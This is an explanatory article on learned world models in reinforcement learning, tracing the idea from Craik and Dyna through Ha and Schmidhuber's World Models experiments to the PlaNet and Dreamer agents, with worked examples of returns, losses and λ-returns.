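# Learned world models and planning in imagination

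## What is a learned world model, and how can an agent plan with one?

In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning by trial and error, a world model predicts what will follow from an agent's actions. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or any other system that acts and then receives the consequences. Given a situation and a possible action, the model outputs a likely next situation, usually with a prediction of how well the agent has done. The agent can feed that output back into the model with another action to predict a second step, then a third, and so compare several futures before it acts. A learned world model is one fitted to recorded experience, normally by training a neural network, rather than built from hand-written rules.

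The reasons to plan with a learned model are mostly practical. Trial and error in the real world is slow, and with a robot arm or a car it can be dangerous. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) adds that an agent that has learned how objects move can reuse that knowledge for a new task, because only the goal has changed. However, the agent must also learn the model, and badly wrong predictions can leave it worse off than if it had no model.

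### The loop and its vocabulary

At each time step t, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera frame, and chooses an action aₜ. The environment then returns a new observation and a single number, the reward rₜ. Designers specify the task through the reward. For example, a robot arm might receive +1 for each object it picks up, or an agent in a maze might receive −1 for every time step before it gets out. The state sₜ is a complete description of the environment at time t. The agent often cannot see all of it, since a single frame shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving.

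A policy is the agent's rule for acting, written π(a|s): the probability of taking action a in state s. In current systems a neural network usually computes it. A good policy maximises the return, which adds up all the rewards still to come and gives later ones less weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward on the first step counts in full, one on the second step counts for 90%, and one on the third for 81%. A reward of 1 on every step forever then adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, the same as ten undiscounted rewards, so researchers say the effective horizon is about ten steps. At γ = 0.99, it is about a hundred. The horizon is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.9, the eleventh reward has about a third of its full weight.

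The value function V(s) is a learned estimate of the return an agent can expect from state s if it keeps following its policy. Q(s, a) estimates the return if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. A state can have a high value even if it gives no immediate reward. For example, a chess program rewarded only for winning gets nothing for a strong position in the middle of the game, but the position has a high value because it tends to lead to a win. When planning, an agent with a good value function can imagine just a few steps ahead and use the value of the last imagined state to estimate the rest of the return.

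The predictive part of a world model is its transition model, p(s′|s, a), which gives the probability that state s′ comes next when the agent takes action a in state s. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 works, describes the learned version as a mapping T: S × A → Π(S), from a state and an action to a probability distribution over next states. The output has to be a distribution because the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, and because a model that has seen only part of the state cannot predict the next one with certainty.

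Few modern models predict the true state, which is never available to them, and many don't predict raw pixels either. They work with a latent state zₜ, a short list of numbers that an encoder network produces by compressing the observation. Oh describes the usual procedure for running such a model forward. The agent encodes its latest observation into z and combines it with a running memory h of earlier observations and actions, which can hold information missing from the latest frame, such as the ball's speed. The policy picks an action. The model updates h with that action and draws a predicted z for the next step. The predicted z then replaces the encoded one, the policy picks again, and the cycle continues without new observations for as many steps as the designer allows. A decoder network can turn any z back into a picture, which helps with training and lets people see what the model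 has predicted, but the policy doesn't need the pictures.

### Written simulators and learned ones

Early chess programs could look ahead without learning a model because their programmers gave them the rules. DeepMind's board-game programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero also had an exact model from the start, so they didn't have to learn one (Alver and Precup, 2022, *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*). Nobody can write such rules for a cluttered kitchen, and an agent that plays a video game from the screen has no access to the source code. In both cases, the agent has to infer from experience what its actions do.

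Besides differing in accuracy, a learned simulator is usually harder to query than a physics engine or a game engine. A programmer can look up the mass or position of any object in a physics engine at any moment. When Wang and colleagues audited 163 papers that built learned world models, only 6 offered a way to look up such properties while the model was running. They describe these systems as sampling patterns from the training data rather than solving laws of motion. Their survey leans heavily towards models that generate video, and the missing interface is probably a bigger problem for an engineer checking a design than for an agent that only needs to choose an action.

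An agent can also learn without a simulator. In model-free learning, it acts, collects real rewards and adjusts its policy or value function directly. A model-free game-playing program can learn to set traps several moves deep because positions that led to wins have acquired high values, even though it cannot work out what a given move would lead to. Model-based learning also uses this experience to train a model, which gives the agent a second way to improve its behaviour. In McGill University's lecture slides *Model-Based RL* (2026), "planning" means any use of a model to improve a policy or value function. This is broader than the everyday meaning because it includes practice that an agent does long before it needs to act.

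### Two uses of a rollout

A rollout is a sequence of actions and predicted consequences produced by running the world model forward. Some researchers also use the word for real episodes, but Oh reserves "trajectory" for those. Agents use rollouts in two different ways.

In decision-time planning, the agent runs rollouts from its current situation to choose its next action, then repeats the process from the new situation after acting. In imagination training, also called background planning, the agent uses rollouts from many different situations to improve its policy or value function, so it only has to query the network when it acts. Decision-time planning focuses computation on the current choice but delays each action, which is acceptable in a chess game but not when controlling a skidding car.

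A small example shows both at work. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 stands at a fork. The safe path pays 1 at once and nothing afterwards, so its return is 1. The risky path pays nothing for two steps and then, if all goes well, 5 on the third. The agent's world model gives it a 0.5 chance of going well. A reward on the third step has a weight of 0.9² = 0.81, and the predicted return of the risky path is therefore

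0.81 × 5 × 0.5 = 2.025

The agent takes the risk, which is a mistake if the true chance of success is below about one in four. The discount factor also affects the choice. At γ = 0.5, the same prediction gives a value of 0.25 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.625, so the agent chooses the safe option even though its model hasn't changed.

With decision-time planning, the agent does this calculation when it reaches the fork. It might run a thousand rollouts down the risky path. About five hundred would end in a payoff worth 4.05 after discounting and the rest in nothing, for an average close to 2.025. With imagination training, the agent has already practised the fork inside its model. Each imagined success raised its estimate for the risky path slightly and each imagined failure lowered it, until the estimate hovered around 2.025 and the policy came to favour that path. The agent then follows this policy at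 the real fork without simulating anything.

Alver and Precup compared agents that plan at decision time with agents that learn from imagined rollouts. They proved that, for simple agents that keep their estimates in a table, the two approaches achieve equal returns once both agents' models are good enough for planning in them to yield the best real behaviour. With neural networks, they expected a gap because a partly trained model produces bad rollouts. An agent that trains its value network on those rollouts may keep poor value estimates long after the model has improved. Their decision-time planner trains its value network only on real experience and uses each rollout for a single choice. In their experiments, it did as well as the other agent or better. However, the experiments were small illustrations and the agents had no separate policy network, so the result may not hold for larger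 systems that train one in imagination.

### Where the idea came from

Accounts of world models usually start with a hypothesis about human thought from the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) suggested that an organism might carry a "'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions" in its head. It could then try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arose. By a model, Craik meant a physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time, even if it looks different. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations so that its output rises and falls as the tide does. He divided prediction into three steps: translate the outside process into symbols, derive further symbols from them, and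 translate the result back. An agent that plans with a learned world model follows much the same order when it encodes an observation, rolls the model forward and acts. Craik also warned that any such model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

Working versions with neural networks appeared around 1990. Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, paired two recurrent networks, whose internal loops give them a memory. A control network chose actions, and a model network learned to predict the control network's next inputs, including "pain" units whose target value was always zero. To improve the controller, Schmidhuber held the model fixed, treated it as an "emulator of the environmental dynamics" and calculated how a small change to each of the controller's weights would change the total predicted pain.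 Designers could train the model first, on random interactions, or train both networks together. Schmidhuber thought joint training was more efficient because the model would concentrate on situations the controller encountered. But he warned that an imperfect model gives the controller wrong corrections, and that a controller stuck repeating the same "silly actions" never generates the experience needed to correct the model.

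*Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, 1990) described a method closer to decision-time planning. One network proposed a plan, and before the agent carried it out, the method refined it by passing corrections back through a chain of copies of the learned model. The paper demonstrated the method on a robotics task and on pole balancing.

Richard Sutton's Dyna is the clearest ancestor of imagination training. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, combined trial-and-error learning and planning in one process, "operating alternately on the world and on a learned model of the world". By 1991 he was calling the learned part a "world model". In the best-known variant, Dyna-Q, the agent takes a real step and updates both its model and its value estimates. Then, before the next real step, it repeatedly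 draws a state and an action, gets the model's prediction and applies the same update to that:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one. The step size α sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate.

Suppose that in the fork example all estimates start at zero, α is 1 and the agent's first trip down the risky path succeeds. The real updates change only the estimate for the third step, which rises to 5. A second successful trip would raise the estimate for the second step to 4.5, and only a third would raise the estimate at the fork, to 4.05. Dyna-Q can make those two further updates from its model after a single real trip. Its estimates will be too high at that stage, because the model has recorded one success and no failures.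 If the model later records both outcomes about equally often, then with a smaller α the estimate at the fork drifts down towards 2.025.

The phrase "world model" became popular again after Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent inside a "dream" generated by its own model and then transferred the policy to the real game. They described the work as distilling ideas from papers published between 1990 and 2015.

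### Other things that go by the name

The term has since spread well beyond agents that plan. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from World Labs, a company that builds such systems, calls it one of the most overloaded terms in AI and sorts its uses by output. Renderers produce pixels for people to look at. They include video generators such as Google's Genie 3, which draws an explorable scene frame by frame as a user moves through it. Simulators produce the scene itself, with geometry and physics that other programs can compute on, which is the aim of systems that generate 3D scenes. Planners produce actions. Oh instead distinguishes explicit models, which someone can run forward, from implicit ones, where a network has learned regularities about the world but has no separate predictor to run. Most planning research relies on compact latent models, but these are now a minority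 of what people call world models. Of the 163 papers Wang and colleagues surveyed, 29 were on latent models and 63 used diffusion, the technique behind many image and video generators.

Here "world model" has its older, narrower meaning of a learned model that predicts the results of an agent's actions and serves as a simulator for choosing or learning actions. A video generator such as Genie 3 counts if an agent practises in it or consults it before acting, but not if a person controls it. A 3D scene that an architect walks through doesn't count either. A network that maps observations directly to actions is a policy rather than a world model. A world model's prediction can be an image, a latent code, a sentence describing what happens next, or only future rewards and values.

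## How does an agent learn to act inside a simulation it has built?

The simplest complete example is the system from *World Models* (2018). Later agents perform better, but this one is small enough to follow from start to finish. Ha and Schmidhuber trained its three parts one after another: a vision model V, a memory model M and a controller C. They tested it on a car-racing game, where the controller practised in the real game and took only internal codes from the world model. They also tested it on a scenario from the shooting game Doom, where the controller practised entirely inside the world model.

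### The three parts

The system first shrinks each frame to 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers. V is a variational autoencoder, an encoder and a decoder trained together. The encoder compresses each frame into a code z, which has 32 numbers for the car game and 64 for Doom. Training reduces the difference between the original frame and the decoder's copy, so the code keeps what matters most for redrawing the frame. In the "variational" part, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and the system draws the actual value at random from that distribution. A penalty keeps the distributions close to a standard bell curve. According to Ha and Schmidhuber, this makes the world model more tolerant of unrealistic codes that M may generate later.

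M is a recurrent neural network. Its running memory, the hidden state h, is a list of 256 numbers in the car game. From this memory, the current code and the chosen action, it predicts the next code:

P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

M predicts each number in the code as a probability distribution, which it builds by blending five bell curves with different centres, widths and weights. The blend lets M represent several possible outcomes separately. For example, a monster in Doom either fires or doesn't, and a model that could output only one best guess would tend towards an average that matches neither outcome. To run M forward, the system picks a curve according to the weights and draws a value from it.

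C is about as simple as a controller can be:

aₜ = W꜀[zₜ hₜ] + b꜀

Here [zₜ hₜ] is the code and the hidden state joined into one list, W꜀ is a table of weights and b꜀ is a set of constants. Each action is a weighted sum of 32 + 256 = 288 numbers, plus a constant. The car has three controls (steering, accelerator and brake), so C has 3 × 288 + 3 = 867 parameters, compared with about 4.3 million in V and about 422,000 in M.

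Ha and Schmidhuber kept the controller, C, small because it has the hardest learning problem. The vision model, V, and the memory model, M, can be trained against a correct answer at every frame, but C has only a total score at the end of each episode, which doesn't show which of its many steering decisions earned it. They trained C with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that needs only these scores. It samples 64 candidate sets of weights from a bell-shaped distribution, runs each for 16 episodes, and then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates with the best average scores.

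### Driving with the model's memory

The car-racing game generates a new track for every episode. According to *Convolutional Reservoir Computing for World Models* (Chang and Futagami, 2019), a track has N tiles, usually around 300, and the car earns 1000/N points for each tile it passes and loses 0.1 for every frame. The episode ends when the car has passed every tile or after 1,000 frames, so a full lap is worth at least 900 points. An agent solves the game if it averages 900 over 100 consecutive tracks, which leaves room for very few mistakes. Ha (2018) says in *world models experiments*, a guide to reproducing the work, that he finds it hard to score above 900 consistently by hand.

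Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 episodes of an agent pressing the controls at random. They trained V on the frames, then trained M on the resulting codes and the recorded actions. Neither model received any information about rewards, so V could not learn which details mattered for the task. It reproduced unimportant brick patterns on the walls in Doom but failed to reproduce the road tiles that the car had to drive over in the car game.

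C then learned to drive in the real game. At each step, V encoded the real frame as z, C chose an action from z and M's hidden state h, the game advanced, and M updated h. C used the hidden state from which M made its predictions, but M never ran forward to generate possible futures. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to a racing driver who reacts by instinct rather than working through alternatives. The world model supplied useful inputs, but the agent neither trained in imagination nor planned at decision time.

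The world model didn't save much real experience. In each generation, the evolution strategy tested 64 candidates in the real driving environment, for 16 episodes each, and it ran for 1,800 generations. That is more than 1.8 million episodes, compared with the 10,000 used to train the world model.

The controller averaged 632 when its only input was the frame code z, and it wobbled along the track and missed the sharper corners. Adding a layer of 40 units to the controller raised the average to 788. The linear controller averaged 906 when given both z and h, which solved the game and beat the previous best of 838 on the public leaderboard.

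Ha and Schmidhuber credited the improvement to M's ability to predict what was likely to happen next. Tallec and colleagues tested this with their own reimplementation, described in their blog post *World Models* (2018). Their agent scored 860 with a trained M and 870 when M kept its random initial weights. They suggest that even an untrained recurrent network mixes information from earlier frames into its hidden state, and that this is enough to reveal the car's speed, which a single frame cannot show. Chang and Futagami used random, untrained networks for both vision and memory and still reached 901.

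Random networks don't always work. In *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, Risi and Stanley (2019) kept the original architecture, gave V and M random weights and evolved only the controller, but it failed to learn to drive. Chang and Futagami had used longer codes and tuned the scale of their random memory weights, which may explain the difference. Risi and Stanley reached a score of 903 when they evolved all three parts together for driving score alone, without training any of them to redraw frames or predict codes. The controller clearly needed some memory of the recent past, but there is little sign that this memory had to be trained to predict.

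### Learning Doom without playing it

In the Doom scenario, called Take Cover, monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs at the agent, which can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of frames the agent survives, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. It solves the task if it averages more than 750 frames over 100 consecutive episodes.

Ha and Schmidhuber again trained V and M on 10,000 episodes of random play, but M also had to predict whether the agent would die in the next frame. The car game's M predicted only the next code, so an imagined drive had no score. In Take Cover the score depends only on survival, so predicting death is enough to compute it. Without that prediction, every imagined episode would run to the limit. A controller that walked into fireballs would score as well as one that dodged them, and the evolution strategy would have no basis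 for selecting the better one.

The simulator ended an episode whenever M's predicted probability of death exceeded 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber found this more stable than drawing the outcome at random, because death is unlikely on any single frame. Random draws are probably less stable because small errors in the predicted probability add up over many frames. If M gave every harmless frame a 1% chance of death, the average episode would end after about a hundred frames.

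An imagined episode starts from the code of a real opening frame. C takes the code and M's memory as input, in this version 64 + 1,024 = 1,088 numbers, and computes a single value between −1 and 1. The lowest third of that range means left, the middle third stay and the highest third right. The rollout then runs as usual, with M also estimating the chance of death at every step, until the agent "dies" or reaches the limit. The evolution strategy works as it did for the car, except that all the episodes it scores are imaginary.

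M had learned from recordings alone to move the agent in the chosen direction, stop it at the walls and keep several fireballs on course. It did not reliably track the number of monsters, but the controller still worked in the real game without further training. V encoded real frames to replace the codes M had generated, and M kept updating its memory. The agent survived for an average of 1,092 frames, compared with 210 for random play and 820 for the best entry on the leaderboard.

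The same controller had averaged only 918 frames in the simulation, which Ha and Schmidhuber had made more random than the real game, partly to stop the controller from exploiting M's errors. Results in the real game also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556 frames. Wellmer and Kwok (2021) repeated the experiment in *Dropout's Dream Land* and got a lower average of 849 frames, which still passes the threshold.

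The experiment showed that a policy learned in imagination can transfer to the real game. It did not show whether imagined practice was better than real practice, because Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) state in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the conference version of the paper, that they never tried training the controller in the real Doom. Imagined practice was at least convenient, since the whole Doom experiment took under 24 hours on rented cloud machines, according to Ha's guide. The car controller, which had to wait for the real game to run, needed about three days to reach a score of 880 and could take weeks to pass 900.

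Wellmer and Kwok also trained a controller for the car game entirely in imagination, using a model that predicted rewards as well as codes. The controller averaged 388 on tracks in the actual game, even though 90% of the actions in the training data came from an expert driver that averaged 885.

### Why random play was enough, and when it isn't

Take Cover takes place in one room. An agent that moves at random sees fireballs from many angles, dodges some by luck and is soon hit. Ten thousand such episodes contain most of the situations a skilled player would face. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore attribute the success of random data to the simplicity of their tasks.

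Random actions also make it easier to learn what each action does, because they don't depend on the situation. An expert's actions do, so a model can confuse the effects of an action with those of the situation. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) describes a world model of a simple maze, trained on an expert's journeys. With 150 journeys, the model mostly ignored the action it received and predicted whatever the expert would have done next. With 300,000 from the same expert, it responded to actions almost perfectly. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in GameNGen, a neural simulation of Doom for human players. If the player keeps shooting at nothing, an enemy may appear, because shooting in the training data usually meant that an enemy was there.

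Random play is limited as training data because it doesn't get very far into a game. Valevski and colleagues trained one version of GameNGen on random play and another on recordings of an agent as it learned the game. They compared three seconds of simulation from each version with real human play, using a measure of image similarity in which higher is better. Near the starting point, the version trained on random play scored 20.2 and the version trained on the agent's play scored 20.9. At a medium distance, the scores were 16.5 and 20.2. Random players had rarely reached those areas, so the first version had little data to learn from. Both versions did worse far from the start.

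For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber therefore proposed a cycle. The agent acts in the real environment and records what happens. The designers retrain the world model on the recordings and use it to help train a better policy, which the agent then follows to collect the next batch. Each round can take the agent to places that earlier policies couldn't reach, and the new recordings correct the model there. Their own experiments went through the cycle only once.

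Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, ran the full cycle with PlaNet, an agent that plans at decision time. PlaNet started with five episodes of random actions. After every 100 updates to its model, it collected another episode by planning with the current model and adding a little random noise to the chosen actions. The researchers compared this with a version that collected all its data by acting at random, using six simulated control tasks. Collecting data by planning helped on every task, and on three of them the agent couldn't succeed without it. One of the three was a two-legged walker that has to stand up before it can walk, so random actions are unlikely to produce many examples of walking.

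A better policy doesn't always collect better data. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compared two stages of the same robot policy, an early one that tried a wider range of behaviour and the final one. Each world model trained on the same 200 expert demonstrations plus 1,000 episodes, including failures, from one of the stages. The model with the early policy's data predicted more accurately on both tasks and at every distance into the future. Variety is not the only factor, however. In a box-pushing puzzle, *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) found that a language-model agent later learned much less if its world-model training used random moves instead of its own. The random version also replaced the agent's reasoning with one fixed sentence, so the moves may not explain the whole difference.

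Designers can also reward the agent for exploring. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested rewarding it for finding situations that M predicts badly. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) uses a simpler reward, given for reaching screens that look new. For each starting point in a game, a random agent first records 10,000 steps, and then a second agent, trained with this reward, records 100,000 steps in each of two rounds.

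With physical robots, people sometimes search for the world model's errors themselves. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) trained a humanoid's world model on unstructured play. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset then moved around inside the simulation to find places where it went wrong, and the researchers also trained policies to seek out its errors. They then collected more real data in the weak spots and retrained the model, completing seven rounds for the humanoid.

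## How does Dreamer learn behaviour from imagined experience?

Dreamer is a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the parts of their agent one after another and scored the controller on whole episodes. Dreamer trains all its parts together while it is still collecting experience, and its imagined rollouts last only 15 steps. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the third version. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, gave the final account of it.

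The third version of Dreamer has a world model and two smaller networks: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is the value function. The actor learns only from experience simulated by the world model.

### Guess first, then correct

Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model, a design that Hafner and colleagues introduced with PlaNet, their decision-time planner. Its state consists of a deterministic memory hₜ and a latent state zₜ, which the model samples from a distribution. The model performs four operations at each time step.

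First, it updates the memory from the previous memory, latent state and action:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

This step does not use the new frame. In a game like Take Cover, the memory might now record that a monster was about to fire and that the agent has just stepped left.

Second, the model guesses the new latent state from memory alone:

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". The distribution might give a 70% chance to codes in which the monster has fired and a 30% chance to codes in which it hasn't.

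Third, once the frame xₜ arrives, an encoder network corrects the guess by using both the memory and the frame:

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

If the frame shows a fireball, nearly all the probability moves to codes that contain one.

Fourth, the model uses hₜ and zₜ to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and to reconstruct the frame. The continuation flag cₜ serves the same purpose as the death prediction in the Doom experiment.

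During imagination, the model has no frame to check its prediction against, so it skips the correction and continues from the prediction. The other operations stay the same, except that Dreamer doesn't need to generate an image.

Hafner and colleagues tested PlaNet with only the random or only the deterministic part of its state, and found that it needed both on all six of their control tasks. With a purely random state, the model had trouble retaining information for more than a few steps, because the information had to pass through a new random draw at each step. With a purely deterministic state, it could represent only one future, and the agent did not learn at all. They suggest that the randomness may also have added a safety margin, because a plan had to score well despite some noise.

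### What each part of the loss does

A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. At every time step of a recorded sequence, Dreamer's world model has the loss

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

The prediction loss covers the fourth operation:

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Each term is small when the model gave a high probability to what actually happened. The terms cover the frame, the reward, and whether the episode continued. The frame term forces the latent state to carry enough information to reconstruct the frame.

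The other two losses compare the guess with the correction:

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ))])

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts another. Suppose the latent state recorded only whether a monster had fired, and the frame shows that it has. If the guess put the chance of firing at 10%, the divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.3, and if it put the chance at 50%, the divergence is ln 2 = 0.7. A confident correct guess would bring the divergence close to zero.

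The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient" and means that training treats whatever is inside the brackets as fixed. The dynamics loss, L_dyn, keeps the correction fixed and moves the guess towards it, which teaches the model to predict. The representation loss, L_rep, keeps the guess fixed and moves the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict. L_rep has a tenth of the weight of L_dyn, so the model mostly learns to predict the code rather than to simplify it.

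A code can be simplified too far: one that never changed would be perfectly predictable but useless. The max(1, …) guards against this by switching off both losses once the divergence falls below 1, so training concentrates on frames and rewards. Hafner and colleagues report that earlier world models needed a different weight on the representation loss for different kinds of images. Detailed 3D scenes needed strong simplification, while simple games in which a single pixel may matter needed very little. The low weight and the cut-off together let them use the same setting for all kinds of images.

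### Practice in short rollouts

Dreamer stores its real experience and repeatedly samples sequences from it. The encoder turns these into latent states, and the agent can start an imagined rollout from any of them. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version, which drew 50 sequences of 50 steps for each update and imagined 15 steps from every state. This produced 37,500 imagined steps per update without any new steps in the real environment.

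The model's errors build up less over short rollouts, but 15 steps are too few to show most of an action's consequences. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. If an agent received the same reward on every step forever, a 15-step rollout would cover only about 4% of its return, and the critic would have to estimate the rest.

Dreamer combines imagined rewards with the critic's estimates in a quantity called the λ-return (lambda-return). It works backwards from the end of the rollout:

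Rₜ = rₜ + γ((1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁)

Here vₜ₊₁ is the critic's estimate for the next state, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026), a variant of the third version, uses this formula but also multiplies everything after rₜ by the continuation flag. At the last state of the rollout, the λ-return is the critic's estimate.

The formula is easiest to follow in a two-step rollout. Let γ be 0.9 and λ be 0.5. The first action brings an imagined reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. The critic values the second state at v₂ = 0.5 and the final state at v₃ = 2. Starting from the end, R₃ = 2, and so

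R₂ = 1 + 0.9(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2) = 2.8

R₁ = 0 + 0.9(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8) = 1.485

Suppose the critic had valued the first state at v₁ = 1. The return calculated from the rollout is 1.485, which is 0.485 higher, so Dreamer makes the first action more likely in similar states, even though that action itself earned no reward. It reinforces the second action more strongly, because the return of 2.8 exceeds the critic's estimate of 0.5 by 2.3. The critic also learns from these returns, moving its estimate for the first state from 1 towards 1.485 and its estimate for the second from 0.5 towards 2.8.

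The choice of λ can change whether an action looks better or worse than expected. With λ = 0, the first return would depend only on the next reward and the critic's estimate of the next state, giving 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The first action would look worse than expected because the critic still underestimates the second state. With λ = 1, the return would use all the imagined rewards and only the last of the critic's estimates, giving 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52. This relies less on the critic but more on a single rollout, which may have been lucky. Dreamer uses λ = 0.95, which would give about 2.42.

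The continuation flag matters just as much. If the model predicted that the episode would end right after the reward of 1, the second return would fall to 1 and the first to 0.9(0.25 + 0.5) = 0.675. The first return would then be below the critic's estimate of 1, so the same opening action would now look worse than expected.

One rollout is a noisy test of an action, so each rollout changes the actor only slightly, and its updates average over thousands of them. Dreamer also gives the actor a small bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out, so that it keeps trying alternatives. The third version trains the critic on recorded real sequences as well as imagined ones, with 0.3 times the weight on the real ones, to help in environments where rewards are hard to predict.

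The agent uses imagined rollouts only during training. When it acts in the real environment, the world model still updates its memory and encodes each new frame into a compressed view of the scene. The actor then picks an action from the result, "without lookahead", as Hafner and colleagues put it.

### From PlaNet to the third version

PlaNet had the same kind of world model but no actor or critic, so it had to search for each action. It started with a bell curve for every action in a 12-step plan and drew 1,000 plans from these curves. It ran each plan through the model, added up the predicted rewards, and refitted the curves to the best 100. After ten rounds, it took the first action of the average plan, then planned again from the next frame. Each decision therefore required 120,000 imagined steps. After only 500 episodes of real experience, PlaNet roughly matched D4PG, a leading model-free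 agent trained for 100,000 episodes, on five of the six tasks. But rewards beyond the twelfth step did not affect its choices.

The first version of Dreamer kept PlaNet's world model but replaced PlaNet's search with an actor and a critic. Hafner and colleagues compared the agents on 20 simulated control tasks, in which an agent can earn up to 1,000 points per episode. After 5 million steps, Dreamer averaged 823 points and PlaNet 332. D4PG averaged 786 after 100 million steps. Dreamer also ran faster than PlaNet, taking about 3 hours per million steps compared with 11.

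Much of the gain came from the critic. An actor that Hafner and colleagues trained only on the rewards inside the rollout was short-sighted, much like PlaNet. Both could learn to walk, where good reactions are enough, but failed on tasks such as swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, where the reward comes later. With the critic, Dreamer did well even when the rollouts were short.

The first version of Dreamer trained its actor much as Schmidhuber trained his controller in 1990, by working back from the predicted values, through the fixed world model, to the actions. The third version uses a simpler rule called Reinforce, which needs only the difference between the λ-return and the critic's estimate, as in the worked example.

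In PlaNet and the first Dreamer, the random part of the state was 30 numbers, each drawn from its own bell curve. Dreamer's second version, from 2020, and later ones use a set of discrete choices instead. In the default model of the third version, each choice selects one of 64 codes. Discrete choices help because a single bell curve can blur distinct outcomes together, which is also why Ha and Schmidhuber blended several bell curves. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (Wong, 2026) gives the example of a path that forks left and right, which a single bell curve may average into a middle path that doesn't exist. A discrete code can put half its probability on left and half on right, with none in between.

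Wong tested a different remedy in a simple game of tag, in which the pursuers switch at random between chasing the agent and cutting it off. He went back to bell curves but kept two separate guesses about the present state at once. The agent scored 4.5% better than one with a single guess, which tended to freeze for a moment when a pursuer changed tactics. This fits the explanation, but the gain is small, the test covered only one game, and Wong did not compare his agent with the discrete version. When he added more guesses and used the critic to discard the unpromising ones, performance collapsed. He suspects that the critic favoured unrealistic futures.

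Discrete states helped the second version to exceed human performance on Atari games, a standard collection from the 1970s and 1980s. The third version was meant to work on new tasks without adjustment, and there the main obstacle was scale. In the tests of the third version, Dreamer scored 100 points in the Atari game Boxing and about 1.55 million in Atlantis. A network trained on ordinary squared errors can become unstable with targets as large as those in Atlantis, while settings that suit Atlantis may learn very slowly in Boxing. Hafner and colleagues therefore compress large numbers with a function they call symlog:

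symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

The symlog function turns 100 into 4.6 and 1.55 million into 14.3, leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged, and works for negative numbers too. Dreamer applies it directly to sensor readings. For rewards and returns, the network instead spreads probability over fixed values, which follow the inverse of symlog and so are spaced further apart the further they are from zero. If two neighbouring values were 2 and 4, a target of 2.5 would become 75% on 2 and 25% on 4. Because the network learns only probabilities, the size of its corrections no longer depends on the size of the reward. Keeping a distribution also lets the critic represent a situation that usually gives no reward but occasionally gives a large one.

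Dreamer's actor receives a fixed bonus for trying alternatives. Without scaling, this bonus would be negligible in a game with large rewards, such as Atlantis, and overwhelming in one with tiny rewards. Dreamer therefore divides its returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, so that most fall within a range of about 1. It does this only when the gap is larger than 1, because when rewards are so rare that all returns are close to zero, dividing by a tiny gap would mostly magnify noise.

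Hafner and colleagues removed these techniques one at a time on 14 varied tasks. Each technique improved average performance, although most mattered only on some tasks. The treatment of the two divergence losses helped most, followed by rescaling returns and then the spread-out values for rewards and returns.

### One configuration, more than 150 tasks

Hafner and colleagues tested the third version of Dreamer on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari games, 3D mazes, simulated robots and the building game Minecraft. They kept the learning rates, loss weights and other settings the same for all of them, but adjusted how much the agent trained per step of real experience to suit how much experience each benchmark allows.

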